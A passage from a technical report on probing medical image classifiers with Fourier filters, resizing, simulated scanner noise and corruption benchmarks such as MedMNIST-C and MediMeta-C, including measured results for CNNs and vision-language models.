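Yin and colleagues used a hard-edged square instead of a disc. A square's corners are 1.4 times as far from its centre as its sides are, so the square keeps finer diagonal stripes than horizontal or vertical ones. They describe both kinds of filter by the width of the square kept. On a 32-pixel image, their low-pass filter of width 15 keeps 225 of the 1,024 coefficients. Their high-pass filter of width 31 keeps 961 and deletes the other 63, including the average brightness.

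### High-pass, band-pass and notch filters

The other filters are derived from the low-pass mask. In the table, *G*ₐ is a Gaussian mask with cut-off *a*, and *b* is a higher cut-off than *a*.

| Filter | Mask | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass | *G*ₐ | Frequencies below about *a* |
| High-pass | 1 − *G*ₐ | Frequencies above about *a* |
| Band-pass | *G*_b − *G*ₐ | Frequencies between about *a* and *b* |
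| Notch | 1 − (*G*_b − *G*ₐ) | Everything except that band |

Notch filters made from Gaussian masks only partly remove their target band. If *b* is twice *a*, the band-pass mask peaks at 0.47, so the matching notch leaves at least 53% of the amplitude at every frequency in the band. A test that must remove the band completely should use a hard-edged ring, or one with a flat bottom and short sloping sides.

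A notch filter suppresses one frequency band and leaves the rest of the image intact, which shows whether a classifier can work without that band. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) filtered images of prostate tissue this way, suppressing one octave at a time (a band whose upper limit is twice its lower limit) and measuring how much the predictions changed. For networks trained on ordinary stained slides, the band above 56 cycles per image accounted for 51% of the total change. For networks trained on infrared images of the same tissue, frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image accounted for more than 70%.

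Comparing octaves is fairer than comparing bands of equal width. If an image's power falls as 1/*ω*², each octave contains about the same total power, because finer octaves contain more patterns but each is weaker. Medical images follow that rule only roughly. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter method, which scales each notch so that every band causes the same distortion in pixel values. Differences in results between bands then can't come from the size of the change. The matched-noise baseline also controls for the size of the change when testing a single filter.

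Another option is to scramble a band instead of deleting it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes keeping the magnitude of every coefficient but randomising the angles within chosen bands. The stripes in those bands keep their full strength but shift position, so they no longer add up to edges or specks. The image keeps its mean and overall contrast, which avoids most of the brightness problems that follow high-pass filtering.

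### Average brightness and normalisation

A high-pass filter sets the zero-frequency coefficient to zero, so the filtered image has an average brightness of zero and about half its pixels are negative. An ordinary image file can't store negative values, and clipping them to black would remove the dark side of every edge.

The remaining contrast is also very low, and classifiers are sensitive to contrast. Most classifiers first subtract the mean brightness of the training images and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose these are 0.30 and 0.25, and a high-pass image has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. After normalization, clean images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the high-pass image has a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The classifier therefore receives a nearly uniform dark image, and its AUC will probably drop sharply whether or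 not the classifier uses fine detail.

The remedy is to restore the original mean *μ*ₒ and standard deviation *σ*ₒ. If the filtered image *x*_f has mean *μ*_f and standard deviation *σ*_f, the restored image is

$$x_{\text{out}} = (x_f - \mu_f)\,\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_f} + \mu_o$$

*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte et al., 2024) applied this formula after flattening the spectrum of medical images. In the example above, the formula multiplies both the fine detail and the detector noise by 12.5. Restoring only the mean keeps the detail at its natural contrast. The two versions can give very different AUCs, so researchers should state which one they used for a high-pass result and, ideally, report both.

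Scaling each image by its own factor can also erase evidence. A mammogram with many microcalcifications has more fine detail than one without, and using one factor for the whole dataset preserves that difference, while separate factors even it out. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used dataset-wide statistics, recomputing the training set's mean and standard deviation for every filter setting.

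The success of training on high-pass images can depend on whether the test images are filtered too. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks on high-pass CIFAR-10 photographs, and the networks classified only about 15% of normal photographs correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers attribute this to the tiny amount of energy at high frequencies. However, networks that Yin and colleagues trained and tested on high-pass images were right about half the time among 1,000 categories, so the switch to unfiltered test images probably explains much of the failure.

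Optical coherence tomography uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. In *Facilitating deep learning through preprocessing of optical coherence tomography images*, a network trained on high-pass filtered scans diagnosed retinal disease more accurately than one trained on the original scans, and it reached its final accuracy sooner. A filter can't add information, so the gain must come from making the scans easier to learn from. According to the paper, the original scans should work as well or better with enough data and a large enough network.

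### Cut-offs in millimetres

The Fourier transform counts cycles across the whole image. If an image is *W* pixels wide and each pixel covers *p* millimetres, a pattern with wavelength *λ* has the index

$$k = \frac{W\,p}{\lambda}$$

A frequency's index is the number of times its wavelength repeats across the image, so the same index can correspond to different physical sizes on different scanners. In a mammogram 200 mm wide, a 2 mm wavelength repeats 100 times and has index 100. At 0.1 mm per pixel, the finest wavelength is two pixels, or 0.2 mm, and has index 1,000. On a scanner with a 250 mm field, the 2 mm wavelength has index 125, so a filter set to index 100 on both machines would cut at 2 mm on the first and 2.5 mm on the second. Makino and colleagues had mammograms with different pixel sizes, so they set the filter in cycles per millimetre on the breast and converted it for each image.

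Images that aren't square need one more correction. On an image 2,000 pixels wide and 2,500 high, with 0.1 mm pixels, one cycle at frequency index 100 is 2 mm long horizontally but 2.5 mm long vertically, so a circle drawn in index units sets a different cutoff in each direction. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) divides each index by the number of pixels along its own side before computing the distance. Dividing by the side's length in millimetres instead gives cycles per millimetre.

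Many published cut-offs can't be converted to millimetres on the body. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) applied low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and notch filters to chest X-rays and gave the cut-offs as diameters such as 10 and 100. A diameter of 10 could mean five cycles either side of zero, which is a wavelength of 80 mm on a field 400 mm wide, or it could mean ten cycles, which is 40 mm. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, in which radiologists read high-pass images, uses cycles per degree of vision. At a viewing distance of 60 cm, its cut-off of 0.5 cycles per degree is one cycle per 21 mm of screen, and the size on the breast depends on the zoom.

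Papers also define "low" and "high" differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues call the lowest third of the range from the centre to the side of the spectrum low, while *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the lowest quarter of the maximum frequency. On the 2,000-pixel mammogram, these definitions would include wavelengths down to 0.6 mm and 0.8 mm respectively, fine enough to show some microcalcifications. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) counts a pattern in a 32-pixel photograph as low if its two indices add up to 8 or less. On the mammogram, the same limit would include only wavelengths of 25 mm or longer. Researchers should therefore state cut-offs in millimetres, or in micrometres for tissue slides, along with the field size and the type of mask.

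### Resizing as a low-pass filter

An image *n* pixels wide that covers a field of *L* millimetres can't hold wavelengths shorter than 2*L*/*n*. Shrinking the 200 mm mammogram therefore removes fine detail before any deliberate filtering begins:

| Width in pixels | Pixel size | Shortest wavelength | Index of a 2 mm wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.10 mm | 0.20 mm | 100 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 mm | 0.39 mm | 100 |
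| 512 | 0.39 mm | 0.78 mm | 100 |
| 224 | 0.89 mm | 1.79 mm | 100 |
| 64 | 3.13 mm | 6.25 mm | Not present |

Resizing an image to 224 pixels, a common input size, removes every wavelength below about 1.8 mm. An ideal low-pass filter with a 2 mm cutoff then removes almost nothing more, and one with a 1 mm cutoff removes nothing. If the AUC doesn't drop under either filter, the classifier may appear not to depend on fine detail when it never received any. Resizing doesn't change the width of the field, so the index of the 2 mm wave stays at 100, but cropping to half the width halves the index.

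Shrinking an image without smoothing it first also adds false detail, because the program only samples the image at wider intervals. Stripes 1 mm apart repeat 200 times across the mammogram, and 224 samples are too few to capture them. The smaller image shows 24 broad stripes instead, about 8 mm apart. This effect, known as aliasing, turns high frequencies into low ones, and no later filter can separate the false stripes from real shading.

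Resizing can also remove fine detail. Oh and colleagues shrank their tissue images, enlarged them back to the original size and trained new networks for each amount of shrinking. On stained slides, accuracy fell steadily as detail disappeared, and was more than 20% lower when each image was a single uniform colour. On infrared images, it fell by less than 0.5%. They concluded that the infrared networks had learned almost nothing useful from the spatial arrangement of the tissue.

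Low resolution doesn't remove every unwanted cue, though. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), networks learned to tell which collection a chest X-ray came from, scoring 97.35 out of 100 on images 64 pixels wide and 93.67 on images 32 pixels wide. If the field is 400 mm wide, a 32-pixel image can only represent wavelengths of 25 mm or more.

### Fourier heat maps

Filters remove whole bands. The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues instead tests one frequency at a time, by adding a faint wave to the image:

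$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here *X* is the clean image and *U*ᵢⱼ is a pattern of stripes that repeats *i* times across and *j* times down, scaled to an L2 norm of 1. *v* sets the strength of the stripes, and *r* is randomly +1 or −1, where −1 swaps the bright and dark stripes. The researcher adds the stripes to many test images and colours the point (*i*, *j*) on a map by the resulting error rate. Low frequencies appear at the centre of the map and high ones at the edges. The map is symmetric about its centre because (*i*, *j*) and (−*i*, −*j*) describe the same stripes.

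Yin and colleagues used waves with norm *v* = 4 on CIFAR-10 and *v* = 15.7 on ImageNet, and in both cases a normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. These strengths don't transfer directly to larger images. A wave with norm *v* on *N* pixels has an amplitude of *v*√(2/*N*), so a norm of 15.7 on a 224 × 224 image gives stripes that rise and fall by 10% of the brightness range. On a 2000 × 2000 mammogram, the same norm gives about 1%, and matching the original amplitude takes a norm of 140. Too strong a wave is also uninformative. At *v* = 40 on ImageNet, the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the centre of the map, so the map no longer showed differences between those frequencies.

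The method needs a lot of computing because a 224 × 224 image has about 25,000 distinct waves, so a full map from 1,000 images takes about 25 million predictions. In their main comparison of ImageNet networks, Yin and colleagues showed the central 63 × 63 square of the spectrum, which has about 2,000 waves, and put the full maps in the appendix. For a large medical image, testing a few directions and a few wavelengths in equal ratios, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm, is more practical.

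A map of AUC also needs many positive cases, or random variation between points will hide the pattern. The appendix to Yin and colleagues' paper avoids this problem by mapping the average change in the network's internal values and final scores, which requires no labels. A small lesion, such as one 4 mm across, can fall on a bright or a dark stripe of a 50 mm wave, so the stripes should start at a random position in each image.

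A heat map and a filter may disagree without either being wrong, because the heat map measures how a classifier responds to an added pattern, while the filter measures how it responds when frequencies are removed. Added stripes can disrupt a classifier's predictions even at a frequency it never uses for diagnosis. A classifier can also be unaffected by a faint wave across the whole image and still depend on small specks at the same scale.

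Researchers still use heat maps on photographs. *FastDINOv2* (2025) uses them to compare two ways of training a general-purpose image network, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* uses them to compare networks with most of their weights removed. Medical examples are hard to find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) studies chest X-rays without damaging the images. The researchers averaged each image's Fourier magnitudes around rings of equal frequency, sorted images with similar profiles into clusters and measured the AUC in each. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. This method can show where a classifier is likely to fail, but it can't establish that frequency content causes the failures,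 because images with similar spectra may also share a scanner or a type of patient.

### The spectrum of the loss gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues replaced the thousands of added waves with one calculation per image. The loss is the number that training tries to minimise, and it grows as the classifier's score moves away from the correct label. Its gradient records how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The Fourier transform of that gradient, *G*, gives the same information for each wave. The share of the total power at distance *k* from the centre is

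$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{D(i,j)=k} |G[i,j]|^2}{\sum_{D(i,j)\ge 1} |G[i,j]|^2}$$

with distances rounded to whole numbers. Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged *P*ₖ over 1,000 images and called the result Fourier sensitivity. It agreed with tests that added single waves. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had their highest sensitivity and most errors towards the high frequencies, while networks trained on house numbers had both towards the low ones. Lu and colleagues applied a similar measure to CT and MRI classifiers, to compare networks first trained on photographs with networks first trained on medical images.

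The shape of the curve depends partly on the formula. A ring at distance 100 has about ten times as many coefficients as a ring at distance 10, so a classifier equally sensitive to every wave would produce a rising curve. Lu and colleagues integrate over angle, which is equivalent to averaging around the ring and would give a flat line for the same classifier. They also use magnitudes instead of squared magnitudes. Curves from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

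A more serious problem is that some of the high-frequency power comes from the network's design. CNNs shrink their internal grids, often by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. The gradient then flows back only through that value's position, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found such artefacts even in an untrained ResNet-50, and reduced them by replacing max-pooling with averaging. They also found that a trained network's gradient predicted its response to small input changes almost as well after they removed the high frequencies. A peak at high frequencies is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses fine detail. Computing the gradient's spectrum for an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the peak was there before training.

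The gradient also measures only the response to very small changes. A classifier may hardly react when microcalcifications are slightly dimmed but still fail when they disappear. Computing the spectrum takes little compute and helps in choosing which bands to test, but filtering those bands is the stronger test.

### Removing one diagonal at a time

Şirin and colleagues filtered images with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It writes an image as a sum of cosine patterns:

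$$C[p,q] = \sum_{c,\,r} B[c,r]\,\cos\frac{\pi p(2c+1)}{2W}\,\cos\frac{\pi q(2r+1)}{2H}$$

The result is an array of real numbers, so there are no conjugate pairs to keep together. The average brightness is in the top left corner, and patterns become finer towards the bottom right. Each step of *p* adds half a cycle across the image rather than a full one, so the 2 mm wavelength on the 200 mm mammogram has index 200 instead of 100.

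Şirin and colleagues treated each diagonal, where *p* + *q* is constant, as one frequency component. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 coefficients but only 447 diagonals. In one experiment, they deleted a growing number of diagonals from both training and test images and trained a new network for each setting, which took one to six hours. In another, they kept a trained network fixed, deleted a single diagonal from the test images and recorded the fall in accuracy as that diagonal's contribution. This took a few minutes per diagonal. The first experiment has the limits of a retraining control, and the second has those of a test-time perturbation.

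In the test-time version, results for the lowest frequencies need careful interpretation. The first diagonal has a single coefficient, the average brightness, so deleting it shifts every pixel by the same amount. A large "contribution" there may only show that the network performs poorly on darker images. The contribution also depends on image size. When the group shrank images of bowel tissue from 224 to 56 pixels, the contribution of the lowest component rose from 24% to 35%. Results also depend on whether the transform covers the whole image or small blocks, as in JPEG. Deleting the first coefficient from every 8 × 8 block removes each block's average brightness, and therefore nearly all the broad shading in the image.

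### Common errors

The Fourier transform treats an image as a tile that repeats in every direction, so a low-pass filter blurs the left edge into the right. Adding a black border keeps the edges apart, but Halimi and colleagues point out that this padding adds energy at low frequencies. They also warn that scaling an image's width and height by different factors stretches the rings of its spectrum into ellipses.

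| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mask is off centre | Keeping only zero frequency doesn't give an even grey | Check the shift before and after the mask |
| The mask changes one coefficient of a pair | The inverse transform has a large imaginary part | Compute the mask from the distance to the centre |
| The program clips negative values | The dark side of each edge is missing | Restore the mean before saving |
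| The file has too few grey levels | Faint texture turns into flat patches | Store high-pass images as decimal numbers |
| The image wraps round | Brightness leaks in from the opposite edge | Extend the image with a mirrored border, then crop it |
| High-pass images keep a very low contrast | Nearly every patient gets the same score | Test with and without restored contrast |
| The cut-off is an index copied between scanners | Severity curves have the same shape but different positions | Convert to millimetres for each image |
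| The filter is finer than the resized image | Performance is exactly flat at the mild settings | Compute 2*L*/*n* before choosing severities |
| The program shrinks without smoothing | Broad false stripes cover fine texture | Smooth first, then shrink |
| The added wave is too strong or too weak | The heat map is nearly all one colour | Try several values of *v* |

Researchers can catch most filtering and resizing errors before running a classifier by testing an artificial image. They draw stripes of 4, 2 and 1 mm, put them through every step used on the real images and measure the remaining contrast. A Gaussian low-pass filter with a 2 mm cut-off should leave the stripes with 88%, 61% and 14% of their contrast, respectively. If the image is then resized to 224 pixels across a 200 mm field, the 1 mm stripes should disappear, and any broad stripes in their place are aliasing.

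## Adding noise and simulated image faults

Adding noise covers an image's detail with random variation but does not remove it. Researchers add noise either to find out what information a classifier uses or to imitate a fault that a scanner might produce. Gaussian noise suits tests of what a classifier uses because its effect on every frequency is known. Noise that imitates a fault has to resemble the noise that the scanner produces, which differs between kinds of scanner.

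### Why noise hides fine detail first

Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* gives every pixel its own random number. The numbers are independent, so they favour no pattern of stripes over any other, and the expected power of the noise is the same at every frequency. For an image of *N* pixels, the Fourier transform used in this report gives a power of *Nσ*². The power of a typical image falls with frequency *ω* as roughly *A*/*ω*², where *A* depends on the image. The two are equal at

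$$\frac{A}{\omega^2} = N\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \omega^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}$$

Above the frequency *ω*\*, the noise is stronger than the image. Doubling *σ* halves *ω*\*, so if noise with *σ* = 0.02 is stronger than the image at wavelengths below 0.5 mm, that limit rises to 1 mm at *σ* = 0.04 and 2 mm at *σ* = 0.08.

The formula describes the average image, and a particular lesion may be easier or harder to hide. If a lesion covers *n* pixels, the noise in its average brightness is *σ*/√*n*. If the lesion is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings and *σ* is 0.1, the noise in the average is 0.05 for a speck of 4 pixels, which is as large as the contrast. For a mass of 1,600 pixels it is 0.0025, a twentieth of the contrast. A 4-pixel speck that is 0.5 brighter would still stand out. Noise therefore hides features that are both small and faint, while a low-pass filter weakens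 all small features by the same proportion, however bright they are.

Other faults can be measured on the same scale. Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the damaged one, high-pass filtered the difference, and divided the energy of the filtered difference by that of the unfiltered one. Their filter kept 729 of the 1,024 coefficients in a 32×32-pixel photograph, so Gaussian noise should score about 0.71. Fog and reduced contrast score lower because they mostly change broad shading.

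### Noise from real scanners

In the table, *x* is the true brightness of a pixel, *z* is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *K* is the number of photons that a brightness of 1 stands for.

| Noise | Recipe for one pixel | Where it is strongest | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | *x* + *σz* | The same everywhere | Detector electronics |
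| Poisson (shot) | A Poisson count with mean *Kx*, divided by *K* | Relative to the signal, where few photons arrive | X-ray, CT, microscopy |
| Rician | √((*x* + *σz*₁)² + (*σz*₂)²) | Adds a false grey in dark areas | MRI |
| Speckle | *x*(1 + *σz*) | Bright areas | Ultrasound, OCT |
| Impulse (salt and pepper) | Black or white with a set probability | Single scattered pixels | Faulty pixels, transmission errors |

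*RobustMedSAM* (2026), which adapts a model for outlining organs and lesions, assigns noise to modalities in a similar way. These recipes simplify the real physics in ways that affect a test.

X-ray photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that averages 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, and the count at one that averages 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Halving the dose raises the relative noise by a factor of about 1.4. The brightness in the finished file is usually the logarithm of the count with the sign reversed, so that bone appears white. If the spine lets through a twenty-fifth as many photons as the lung, its noise on that scale is five times as strong. Applying Poisson noise directly to the finished file gives a different ratio, because this treats displayed brightness as a photon count.

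A CT scanner computes each slice from hundreds of views, and the standard reconstruction method boosts high frequencies. The noise in a CT slice is therefore not equally strong at all frequencies, and it can form streaks between dense bones. A realistic low-dose test adds the noise to the raw measurements and reconstructs the slice again.

An MRI scanner measures two noisy signals per pixel and usually displays their combined magnitude, which can't be negative. Where there is no tissue, the average brightness is therefore about 1.25*σ* instead of zero, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each signal. This noise, called Rician, is close to Gaussian where the signal is more than about three times *σ*, so the difference matters for dark structures and the background.

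Speckle comes from echoes or reflected light waves that interfere with each other. Its grains usually cover several pixels, but the recipe draws a new number for each pixel, which makes the grain finer. Ultrasound machines also compress brightness logarithmically before display, which turns multiplicative noise into additive noise.

### Choosing the strength

A value of *σ* means little without the brightness scale. CT software maps a chosen window of density values, in Hounsfield units, onto the range from black to white. Noise with a *σ* of 20 units is 5% of the range in a window 400 units wide, but 1.3% in a lung window 1,500 units wide. Some software takes the variance instead of the standard deviation, so a setting of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.1.

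Resizing also changes the strength of the noise. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels by averaging cuts independent noise by a factor of about 4.6, so noise of 0.1 added after shrinking is as severe as noise of 0.46 added before. Benchmarks that add noise to small images can therefore be much harsher than you would expect from their settings. A test meant to imitate a scanner should add noise at full resolution.

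Clipping matters more in medical images than in photographs because many medical images have a black background. On a black pixel, clipping sets negative noise values to zero, so the resulting noise has an average of about 0.4*σ* and a standard deviation of about 0.58*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, the background rises by 0.04 while mid-grey tissue keeps its average brightness, so the test also changes broad shading. Keeping the values as unclipped decimal numbers avoids this if the classifier accepts values below zero. Otherwise, the researcher can add noise only inside the body.

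Storing an image at lower precision can remove weak noise. Converting a 12-bit image to 8 bits merges every 16 brightness levels into one. If a flat area's brightness is in the middle of one of these 16-level ranges, adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels leaves about nine in ten pixels with the same 8-bit value. Compression also changes noise and other simulated faults. ImageNet-C, the standard set of damaged photographs, came as JPEG files, so Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues also tested on uncompressed versions in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019).

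Comparing different faults requires a common scale of severity. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjusted each fault until the damaged image reached a target structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The target was 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level and 0.50–0.59 at the harshest. Because SSIM is averaged over the whole image, wiping out a small lesion hardly lowers it, but a harmless rotation can lower it a lot.

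In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to set the levels instead. For each fault, the radiologists marked the highest strength that left diagnostic features intact and the strength at which diagnosis became difficult but still possible. They also reviewed each damaged image with its question, and the group discarded about 8.3% of the image-question pairs because the damage hid the answer or the text gave it away. This method is better for testing robustness, since the correct answer has to survive the damage. Probing what the classifier uses still requires a full severity curve.

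### MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers the widest range of image types of any set of simulated faults for medical classifiers, with 12 datasets from 9 modalities. It has no MRI scans or mammograms, and its images are 224 pixels wide. The researchers chose faults that each kind of equipment plausibly produces, and also applied JPEG compression and pixelation to every dataset.

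| Images | Noise | Blur | Brightness and colour | Specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness, contrast, saturation | Stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | Gamma correction |
| Skin | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness, contrast | Black corners, printed characters |
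| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Darker, lower contrast | None |
| High-throughput tissue microscopy | Impulse | Gaussian | Brightness, contrast | None |
| Retinal OCT | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Lower contrast | None |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness, lower contrast | None |

Each fault has five severities. The score starts from balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over the categories. Like AUC, it gives a program that calls everyone healthy only 50%, however rare the disease is. The balanced error is 1 minus the balanced accuracy. For network *f*, fault *c* and severity *s*, the benchmark adds up the errors over the severities and divides by those of AlexNet, an older CNN that serves as the yardstick:

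$$\mathrm{BE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures the loss caused by the fault:

$$\mathrm{rBE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^f-\mathrm{BE}_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(\mathrm{BE}_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-\mathrm{BE}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

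Both are then averages over the faults, multiplied by 100 here. Lower is better. The results are means over all 12 datasets:

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, damaged | Drop | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
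| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares and learns how they relate to each other. Its performance dropped far less than that of the four CNNs, and its advantage over AlexNet was largest for noise. ResNet50 had the worst scores relative to AlexNet, although it had done better on damaged photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may explain the reversal.

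VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its relative score (rBE) is above 100. This can happen because the benchmark computes a ratio for each fault before averaging. When a mild fault barely affects AlexNet, the ratio has a small denominator and can dominate the average. A report should therefore give the drop in points beside the ratio.

Di Salvo and colleagues also used the faults for data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes. They applied one fault or none to each image, at a random strength. Without augmentation, a ResNet18 had an average AUC of 84.1 on the damaged test images, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training on the same faults raised it by 9.2 points. The group then repeated the test with whole categories of fault left out of training. For example, a network tested on noise had trained only on blur,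 compression and the other categories. The gain fell to 4.0 points, almost the same as the 3.9 from RandAugment, which applies generic changes to brightness, colour and sharpness.

More than half of the gain depended on training with the same faults used in the test. In the tissue microscopy dataset, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 0.9 when those faults were left out of training. A product trained on the benchmark's faults may score well and still fail on faults that were not simulated.

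### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, classify an image by finding the written description that fits it best, while others answer questions in words. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a benchmark that tests these models with seven image faults at five severities on five modalities. The faults are Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation.

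RobustMedCLIP comes from fine-tuning existing medical models on up to 10% of the clean training images and no damaged ones. The main score divides a model's error under each fault by CLIP's error, averages over the faults and multiplies by 100, so CLIP itself scores 100 and lower is better. RobustMedCLIP scored 70.1 on blood cells, 68.2 on mammograms, 78.0 on chest X-rays and 69.0 on OCT. On retinal photographs it scored 134.1, worse than CLIP.

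The score of 70.1 overstates RobustMedCLIP's robustness because it is relative to CLIP, a very weak baseline that identified only 17.8% of clean blood-cell images correctly. Converted back to accuracy, the ratios imply that RobustMedCLIP classified about 80% of the clean images and about 43% of the damaged ones correctly. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed because it was already so low. Much of RobustMedCLIP's lead therefore came from learning the task, and it remained very sensitive to the faults.

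#### Answering questions about damaged images

The choice of severity can change the conclusion about a single model. Cui and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical questions at their SSIM levels, and its accuracy fell by 36.1 points from 67.0%, while the medical model MedGemma lost 3.1 points. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at the levels their radiologists had set, and its average accuracy across five categories of fault was only 2.5 points lower than on clean images. The two benchmarks used different sets of questions, so severity may not explain the whole gap.

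The effect of image faults also depends on the task and modality. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) used 100 healthy and 100 diseased cases for each modality. Noise weak enough to leave chest X-rays readable cut the accuracy of BiomedCLIP, another medical model, from 0.760 to 0.466, slightly below guessing. On brain MRI, the same model scored 0.801 with weak noise, compared with 0.770 on clean scans. Cropping MRI scans raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%. Such increases also show sensitivity to image faults, since the diagnosis had not changed.

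Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each of 40 models the same question ten times. A model that always gives the same answer gets a confidence of 1, and one that spreads its answers evenly gets 0. Accuracy fell as the images got worse, but confidence did not fall correspondingly. The measure is flawed because it gives only 0.56 when ten answers to a four-option question split seven to three, although the most common answer has 70% of the votes. The gap between this confidence and accuracy is therefore not a true calibration error, but how the gap changes between clean and damaged images is still informative.

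#### Judging image quality

A clinic could tolerate these failures if the model flagged bad images so that staff could retake them. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) prompted 16 models to rate the quality of the images in MediMeta-C from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.58% on average, and brightness changes by 0.81%. The largest average fall was 34.4%, for pixelated OCT scans, where diagnosis depends on thin layers.

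Noise sometimes raised the models' ratings instead of lowering them. Impulse noise raised InternVL-14B's ratings of mammograms with calcifications by 31.4%, and the smaller InternVL-8B's ratings of mammograms with masses by 30.8%. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that the models mistook the noise for signs of disease. The experiment did not test that explanation, though white dots do look somewhat like calcifications. Adding irrelevant text that said a clean image came from a world-class institution also raised ratings, by 17.15% on average.

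*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) found that faults with a large effect on the ratings also changed the models' internal values more. It does not treat this change as evidence of a wrong diagnosis. In a separate test, a program outlines brain tumours on clean and damaged scans. The overlap between the two outlines measures only stability, since a program can draw the same wrong outline twice.

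Many of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones. Their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform, but the problems with fault severity and the standard of comparison apply to any model.

### The trade-off in training with noise

Many developers add Gaussian noise to training images to make a classifier more robust. Yin and colleagues showed that this can make it less robust to other faults. They compared normal training, training with Gaussian noise and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of changes. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 photographs, in per cent:

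| Test images | Normal training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |

They base their explanation on the flat spectrum of noise. Fine detail is unreliable in noisy training images, so the network learns to ignore it and rely on broad shading. It then copes better with faults that change fine detail but worse with faults that change shading. The heat maps supported this explanation, showing that training with noise made the network less sensitive to high-frequency waves and more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. When the group added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

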